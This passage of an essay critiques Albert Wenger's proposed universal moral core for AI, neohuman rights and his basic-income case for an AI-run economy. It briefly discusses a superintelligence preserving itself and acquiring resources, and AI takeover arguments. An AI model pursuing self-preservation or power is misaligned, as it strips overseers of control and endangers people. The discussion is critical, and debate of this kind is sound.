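A more modest argument would serve Wenger better. Nearly everybody wants humanity to survive, and people who want that have good reason to protect knowledge and restrain power. This argument doesn't have to derive values from facts because it starts from something people already value. It works less well for machines, since an AI that doesn't care whether humanity survives could follow each step and still not care. The same is true of Wenger's original argument, even if it could be proved perfectly.

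His conclusions have also changed. An earlier version of the core on Continuations had three principles: avoid absorbing states, mobilise resources and sustain the process of proposing and criticising ideas. These aims are reasonable for a human society but alarming for a superintelligence, which could preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its theories in a world with no people left. In Tice and colleagues' tests, self-preservation and acquiring resources are among the temptations a well-aligned model should resist.

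Continuations' *A Proposal for a Universal Moral Core* replaces the list with "Grow knowledge", "Accept the responsibility that comes from power" and "Value the diversity and autonomy of different forms of consciousness". The last principle is a big improvement because it gives a superintelligence a reason to keep people around. But that reason doesn't come from knowledge, and Wenger had earlier rejected consciousness as a basis for values. He now calls all three principles self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics. This is more honest, but it gives up much of what the derivation was meant to achieve, because he can't prove an axiom to someone who denies it.

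The revision also shows the risk of fixing values from the first token of training. A developer who had built the earlier list into a model would now have to retrain it from the beginning. *Machine Morality and Moral Progress* argues that encoding today's moral consensus in machines could entrench it and slow moral progress, and that encoding more progressive norms carries the same risk. Wenger's best protection against such entrenchment is that his core is small and includes the growth of knowledge, which covers moral knowledge. A model that followed this principle would have to remain open to criticism of the other two.

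### Relativists and pluralists

Many philosophers would object to the whole project. In another *Philosophy Mondays* post, Wenger describes how colonialism, fascism and the Holocaust turned many of them against universal values. They asked who gets to declare a value universal, and found that powerful groups had often used such claims to justify oppressing others. Wenger thinks this is a fair question about power, but he believes humanism went wrong because it wasn't universal enough. It left out women and slaves, and feminists and abolitionists later used its own principles to demand their inclusion.

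Wenger is much more critical of relativism, the view that all value systems are equally valid stories, which he attributes to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argues that if no values are better than others, moral progress is impossible. Without moral progress, he says, technology that can affect the whole planet will have terrible consequences.

The first half of this argument is sound against relativism in that strong form. Such a relativist has to say that abolishing slavery was a change but not an improvement, and most people are more confident that slavery was wrong than they are of any theory about values. The second half shows that relativism would be dangerous if people believed it, not that it is false. Relativists can also ask what "better" means. Wenger gives two good answers, though both are themselves value judgments. He says that better principles lead to less violence, and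 that progress reduces the tradeoffs people face. For example, lab-grown meat might let them feed everyone without mistreating animals.

Wenger is wrong to dismiss moral pluralism as "relativism in disguise". Pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin held that there are several genuine values, that they conflict, and that no formula ranks them. Someone who values both freedom and equality can still say that slavery is worse than its abolition, because slavery violates both. Wenger himself believes much of this. On Continuations, he writes that conflicts between values are irreducibly hard and that nobody can settle them by adding up scores. He also wants his moral core to rule out as few ways of life as possible, and would even tolerate a society that heavily censors its own members if it didn't threaten knowledge elsewhere.

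Wenger and his wife Gigi support ValuesLab, which brings philosophers and computer scientists together to work on human values and AI. The Columbia University philosopher Katja Maria Vogt leads the project, which she founded with Jens Haas. One professor it approached did not want to be involved if there was "even a hint of universalism". The lab is less committed to universalism than Wenger is, since it lists pluralism and disagreement among its research questions and treats its answers as work in progress. The Wengers are also offering grants through their Eutopia Foundation to people who challenge the three principles or find technical ways to embed them in AI.

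### If succession is inevitable

In autumn 2025, Wenger tried a different approach and asked what the alternative to universal values would be. He was responding on Continuations to a conversation between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton regards succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans as inevitable and seems untroubled by it. When Sutton asked whether there were universal values everyone could agree on, Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that people still manage to give their children a good education.

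Wenger found this denial jarring. He replied to Sutton that even an inevitable succession could go well or badly for humans, depending on the successors' values. This is right, and it is a good answer to fatalism, since people care how and when they die even though everyone dies eventually. But it doesn't show that the values have to be universal. Patel's remark applies to Wenger's own comparison with a child, since parents with very different values raise decent adults. People need a successor to treat them well, and it could do that without sharing a moral theory with every other mind.

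Wenger then turns to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everybody. He writes that if superintelligence can't be aligned, the only consistent conclusion is that humanity urgently needs universal values to stop anyone from building it, because nothing else could sustain an enforced global slowdown.

The Cold War suggests otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything, but they signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons because neither wanted to die and each could check much of what the other was doing. A halt to AI might work the same way. Wenger could reply that not wanting to destroy the planet is itself a universal value, and it is his plainest example of one. But almost everybody already holds that value, so the obstacles to a halt are disagreement about the danger and distrust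 of rivals. He concedes the first obstacle when he writes that, with AI, "a lot depends on what you believe".

He doesn't expect every superintelligence to adopt his core either. In Continuations' *Universal Moral Core Principle 2*, he writes that the safest number of superintelligences is zero, but that many would be safer than one because competition limits power. He criticises the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models for seeming to assume a single superintelligence with nothing to check it. He hopes that enough well-aligned systems could fight off the others. That hope is hard to reconcile with his argument from entropy. If destroying things is easier than building them, a few hostile systems could do more damage than many friendly ones could prevent.

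### When a machine counts as human

Wenger wants people to follow the moral core too, in how they treat machines. He asks what a superintelligence would learn about humanism from watching people, and mentions industrial meat production as a bad example, though he eats meat himself. He also asks how people will treat neohumans when they arrive. He thinks neohumans count as human and should have human rights because they can create and use knowledge, which he sees as what makes humans human.

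Some AI systems already seem to meet this criterion. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, a problem researchers had worked on for decades. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method it found. The system used existing mathematics and produced a recorded result that others could check and build on, which is what Wenger means by contributing to knowledge. This holds whether or not the system understood the proof, because Wenger deliberately leaves understanding out of his principle. He explains on Continuations that he has no good grasp of what understanding is, in people or in language models.

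Wenger could still exclude the system because his neohumans need general intelligence, and proving theorems doesn't establish that. But this adds a second, much more demanding condition. Most people never prove a new theorem, and newborn babies create no knowledge, yet both have full human rights. If babies qualify because they belong to a species that creates knowledge, Wenger has to explain what group a machine belongs to, and whether a simple chatbot qualifies because more capable systems in its group create knowledge.

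If such systems qualified as human, OpenAI could not own one, because owning a human is slavery. Deleting one might be killing, and if each running copy were a person, a company could quickly create a million voters. Wenger reasonably worries about accidentally creating and mistreating "a large class of new humans", but a test that gives full human rights to a theorem prover is a poor way to prevent that.

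He has been less sure about what else a machine would need. In *Preparing for Superintelligence*, an early post on Continuations, he argued that it wouldn't need emotions, because people vary widely in how they handle them and some are psychopaths. That shows that humans can have unusual emotions, not that they can have none. When he reworked the passage for *The World After Capital*, he left that question open and also asked whether a neohuman must be conscious.

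The latest version of Wenger's moral core points to a better answer. It treats consciousness as valuable in itself, so a whale matters even though it has never recorded anything, and it bases responsibility on power. A theorem prover that could affect people's lives would therefore have duties towards them, but what they owed it would depend largely on whether it was conscious. Wenger has called consciousness "only slightly less elusive than a God" and has no test for it.

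## Income, competition and capital in an economy run by AI

A machine can take a person's job without counting as human. Most economists have long expected people whose work disappears to find other work, since the amount of work isn't fixed. Wenger calls this the "magic employment fallacy" in The World After Capital. American farming and transport used 25 million horses in 1915 but only 3 million by 1960, because tractors, cars and tanks did the work better. People have a wider range of skills than horses, but Wenger worries about their pay, because nothing in economic theory guarantees that the wage at which everyone finds work will be enough to live on.

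AI is quickly getting better at paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index covers self-contained projects that clients can send online, so it is a poor guide to jobs like nursing or plumbing. But freelancers who earn their living from such projects now compete with an AI that can do about two in five of them at least as well as a professional.

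### The case for a basic income

Wenger wants people to leave the job loop, but he fears it could collapse before they have anything else to live on. He proposes to address both with a universal basic income (UBI) that covers food, clothing and housing. In an excerpt from the book on Continuations, he argues that people who can't meet their basic needs without a job, a pension or a partner aren't free to choose where to work or whom to live with. He cites a US survey in which over two-thirds of respondents couldn't afford a $1,000 emergency. With a guaranteed income, people could welcome automation because their livelihoods would no longer depend on stopping it.

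He also makes the less familiar argument that cheap labour holds back innovation. A haulage company has little reason to buy a self-driving truck while somebody will drive for the minimum wage. A basic income would let drivers turn down bad pay, and higher wages would then push the company to automate. This fits his aims, but it means a basic income would speed up the job losses it is supposed to insure people against. A payment too small to live on could therefore leave some people worse off than no payment.

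Wenger prefers cash to public housing and other services because he trusts markets to supply basic goods, and he sees a basic income as a way to shrink government. That should work for food and clothing, since producers can make more when people have more to spend. It works less well for housing in cities that restrict building, where landlords could raise rents once every tenant had extra money. Wenger would say that the payment also lets tenants move somewhere cheaper, and some would do so. He expects technology to make education and healthcare cheap enough for a basic income to cover as well, but the payment itself can't lower those prices.

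### What it would cost

*Universal Basic Income*, an introduction from Wenger's firm USV, cites a commonly used figure of $1,000 a month for each adult and less for each child. It puts the gross cost for the United States at about $3.3 trillion a year. Much of that money would go back to the people who paid it in. The World Economic Forum (2018) illustrates this with a room of 15 people who want to give everyone $2. The gross cost is $30, which the ten richest people cover by putting in $3 each. Everyone then gets $2, so each of the ten richest is $1 down and each of the five poorest is $2 up. The net transfer is $10, a third of the gross cost.

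With a flat tax of 35 percent, the rate in USV's introduction, someone earning $20,000 would pay $7,000 and receive $12,000, a gain of $5,000. Someone earning $100,000 would pay $35,000 and receive the same $12,000, a loss of $23,000. The break-even income is about $34,300.

Supporters who quote only the net cost leave out the harder problem of how higher tax rates affect work. A person at the break-even point pays nothing on balance but still loses 35 cents of every extra dollar earned, and the decision to work another hour depends on that loss. Econlib, which is critical of basic income, calculates that the US government would have to raise every federal tax rate by more than 45.7 percent. Because higher rates discourage the activity they tax, a 45.7 percent increase would bring in just 38.4 percent more revenue if the tax base shrank by only 5 percent. Econlib therefore assumes an increase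 of 50 percent, which would turn a tax rate of 24 percent into 36 percent. A rich country could afford this, but it would be hard to get voters to accept it.

AI could move most income from wages to capital. Wage taxes would then raise less and less money, and any government that wanted to pay for a basic income would have to tax the owners of capital.

### Two futures from one model

Pessimists about an economy run by AI expect a few owners to take nearly everything, while optimists expect goods to become so cheap that people hardly need money. In *Modeling The AGI Economy*, published on Continuations in March 2026, Wenger argued that both groups are describing "different equilibria of the same system", or different states in which one economy could settle. He thinks two policies decide where it settles. Competition makes companies pass on lower costs as lower prices, and redistribution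 gives people money to spend when wages collapse.

He had Anthropic's Claude build a simulation to test this, and he warns that it is "entirely vibe coded and may be buggy". It has four parts:

- **Production.** AI performs some tasks and people perform the rest. AI's share starts at 30 percent and rises along an S-curve over 40 periods, while its productivity grows at a rate the user picks. Another setting, the elasticity of substitution, fixes how easily machines can stand in for people. Above 1, they do so easily. Below 1, human work remains a bottleneck.
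- **Competition.** A number of identical firms, N, each decide how much to produce, given what the others produce. The fewer the firms, the further prices rise above costs. In the textbook version, price divided by cost is 1 / (1 − 1/(N × e)), where e measures how strongly buyers react to prices. If e is 1, two firms charge double their costs and thirty firms charge about 3 percent more than theirs.
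- **Capital.** Ten groups of households start with unequal amounts of capital. In each period, some of it wears out and each group adds part of its income. Richer groups save a larger share.
- **Redistribution.** Net income = (1 − t) × own income + t × average income, where t is the tax rate. This is a basic income paid for by a flat tax, since everybody pays the same rate and gets an equal share of the proceeds.

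With extensive automation, two firms and no redistribution, the poorest tenth can buy less over time even though total output rises sharply. With thirty firms, prices fall but inequality keeps growing. A 40 percent tax with two firms narrows the income gap but leaves prices high. Only competition and redistribution together produce what Wenger calls "AI Utopia", in which output grows and everyone's purchasing power rises.

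A much smaller example shows where these results come from. Suppose an economy produces 200 units of goods and has two households. Both do the same work, but one of them owns all the capital. After automation, wages in a competitive market are a fifth of output, so each household earns 20 units from work and the owner gets another 160. If two firms charge double their costs, half of output turns into profit for the owner, and each household's wages fall to 10. The household without capital ends up with these amounts:

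| | Two firms | Thirty firms |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 10 | 19 |
| 40 percent tax, shared out equally | 46 | 52 |

Competition and redistribution both help, as Wenger says, but redistribution helps far more. Once the tax is in place, going from two firms to thirty adds only 6 units, because the tax already takes back 40 percent of the monopoly profits. If wages fell to nothing, this household would have 0 units without redistribution and 40 with it, however many firms there were.

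That depends on the tax falling on profits as well as wages. If the government taxed only wages, each household would get back exactly what it paid, so redistribution would achieve nothing and only competition would help. Wenger's simulation taxes all income alike, although real tax systems tax labour more heavily. This is probably the most important choice in the model, and he lists it as a policy choice he fixed in advance.

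Much of the rest follows from the simulation's rules. In any one period, the formula for net income reduces the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, by exactly the tax rate, so a 40 percent tax cuts it by 40 percent. Wealth keeps concentrating because richer households save more, and the price formula makes thirty firms charge less than two. Wenger fairly calls the simulation a first cut for building intuition. But he also concludes that it seems to support his view that neither policy is enough alone, which treats it as stronger evidence than it is, because he built both effects into it.

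The small example may understate the benefits of competition because it holds output fixed. Wenger cites work by Barkan (2024) in which more productive AI can lower total output when competition is weak. Two very rich companies might also be better than thirty at lobbying to keep their taxes low, and the simulation does not model lobbying.

*post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* argues more generally that economic papers make most of their claims about reality in their assumptions, and that advanced AI may break assumptions that make sense for a human economy. Wenger's simulation, for example, treats AI as capital that households own, but the neohumans he expects would belong among the households, and a *universal* basic income would have to include them.

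### Wages and ownership

Wenger says that wages might fall below what people need, but full automation doesn't have to lead to that. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If replacing an accountant takes computing that could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, the accountant can still earn about $40 an hour. In the model, average wages stay above their level before AGI but stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero and the owners of computers get nearly all the gains.

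If Restrepo is right, the case for a basic income has more to do with inequality than with survival. But an average wage can hide a lot of hardship. If AI can do an illustrator's work for a few cents of computing, the illustrator can't live on the high wages of surgeons. In the model in *AGI Scenarios*, labour stays scarce and wages stay high until automation passes a threshold. After that, scarcity no longer protects wages. Workers could therefore do well for years and wrongly conclude, shortly before the threshold, that Wenger was mistaken.

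Rudolf (2024) disputes the idea of a world after capital in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Rudolf argues that money is a clumsy way to buy talent today, because talented people are hard to recognise and often want something other than money. After AGI, anyone rich enough could buy AI that replaces talented people, and copy it. People who start with nothing would lose their main way of rising, which is to be good at something. Rudolf also thinks that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, so a government that can run its economy on AI has less reason to.

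Wenger claims that the world has enough capital, and Rudolf claims that owning it will decide who has power. Both claims can be true, and Wenger's own simulation supports Rudolf's, because in it the ownership of capital ruins the poorest households when nobody redistributes.

Rudolf's political argument is the more serious one for Wenger, because a basic income depends on the consent of people who may no longer need its recipients. The book's one reply is a story about the union leader Walter Reuther. A Ford manager asked him how he would collect union dues from robots, and Reuther asked how Ford would get the robots to buy cars. Wenger also cites a 2025 model by Saint-Paul in which the oligarchs who own AI can do better by paying a basic income than by blocking AI to keep a middle class of customers. But owners don't need mass customers if they can sell to each other. The economy could then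 make fewer family cars and more rockets and yachts. Anyone who wants a basic income should probably try to get it into law while employers still need workers, because those workers can strike.

### Monopoly or bubble?

Wenger was already worried about concentration before he built the simulation. In a 2023 post on Continuations, he discussed structural risks, by which he means AI making existing inequalities of wealth and power worse. He wanted many AI systems that users control, and regulation to prevent a few huge models from dominating the market. He also noted that existing rules can make concentration worse. For example, ChatGPT could probably give good legal advice for free, but the rules on practising law might let law firms turn that ability into higher profits.

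Wenger now thinks competition is driving down profits in software. Continuations' *Automated Software* (2026) argues that the era of high profit margins is largely over because customers can have AI write a program instead of buying one. He makes exceptions for databases and for companies such as LinkedIn, whose value comes from their number of users. He also thinks there are too many programmers, and that they have mostly kept their jobs only because large companies are bad at turning productivity into savings. Managers' power often depends on the size of their departments, so they are slow to shrink them. If he's right, employment figures will understate what AI can do until smaller rivals force large companies to cut jobs.

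Lower margins for software could still mean higher margins for the companies whose models write it, but so far those companies are competing hard. In the Continuations post *AI Bubble or Not?*, also from March 2026, Wenger wrote that investors appeared to be paying for much of what customers use, and mentioned estimates that Anthropic may lose thousands of dollars on some $200-a-month subscriptions. He put the chance of a major correction at about 75 percent, possibly as early as 2026 or 2027. He gave the other 25 percent to AI improving itself and becoming cheaper to run quickly enough to make the business profitable. He expected trouble to come from private lenders pulling back, or from stock market listings that would force AI companies to reveal their losses.

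The evidence so far is mixed. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. But Anthropic's listing in November raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4. No listing has yet burst the bubble, if there is one, though Wenger's forecast has another year to run.

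It's hard to square companies that lose money on their customers with the rich duopoly of his simulation, unless they come one after the other. Wenger points out that Amazon and Google emerged from the dotcom crash as dominant companies. A crash in AI could do the same by killing off the weaker labs, and the survivors could then raise prices. He hopes that open-weight models will prevent this, but he adds that they will keep advancing only as long as somebody does the research. (A venture firm has its own reasons to hope so, since the startups it backs would gain from cheap models.)

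### Is capital scarce again?

Companies are behaving as if capital were scarce. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Colossus 2 is first on its September 2026 list of the largest AI data centres, with 946 megawatts for its computers alone, roughly the average use of three-quarters of a million American homes. Even so, Wenger writes in his post on the bubble that people and AI agents use as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as companies can supply.

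Computing is therefore scarce by the economist's test, but it may not be by Wenger's test of need, since nobody goes hungry for lack of an AI chip. He can also say that supply is growing extremely fast. But the argument from need conflicts with his case for a basic income. He expects $1,000 a month to be enough eventually because technology will make healthcare and education cheap. If that technology is AI, chips and power stations become part of the capital that people need. Data centres also compete with homes for electricity. Wenger has conceded that climate change could make capital scarce again, and he should concede the same about AI, at least while the building boom lasts.

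The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson denied in April 2026 that AI will end scarcity. Wenger would agree, since he expects scarcity to shift to attention. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar view by a different argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so growth will come to depend on how much people can afford to verify. Checking takes attention, so this supports Wenger's view that attention is the constraint. But employers would pay for this kind of attention, which might keep people in the job loop, reading what machines have produced, when Wenger wants them to be free to think about something else.

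### What people do with the time

A basic income frees attention only if people use it to work less, and it helps the knowledge loop only if they spend some of that freed time learning or creating. The non-profit OpenResearch ran one of the best tests of this. For three years, it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. It assigned people to the two groups at random, so the larger payment should explain any lasting difference between them.

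Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. More of the freed time went to leisure than to any other activity. Recipients did not move into better jobs, and their education and training did not increase significantly overall, though younger recipients may have studied more.

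This weakens the claim that people will descend into idleness, which Wenger lists among the usual objections, but it also weakens his own theory. By his count of waking hours, 1.3 hours a week is about 1 percent of a person's attention, and little of it went into learning. He could reply that three years is too short for anyone to give up a career, and that leisure includes time with friends and children, which he values. Both points are reasonable, and a trial of 1,000 people could easily miss the few who do something remarkable with their freedom.

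The trial also took place in an economy with plenty of jobs. Wenger's basic income is meant for an economy in which machines have taken many of those jobs and people have free time whether they want it or not. A closer test would pay people who had just lost their work to AI, such as illustrators or programmers, and follow what they did over the next ten years.
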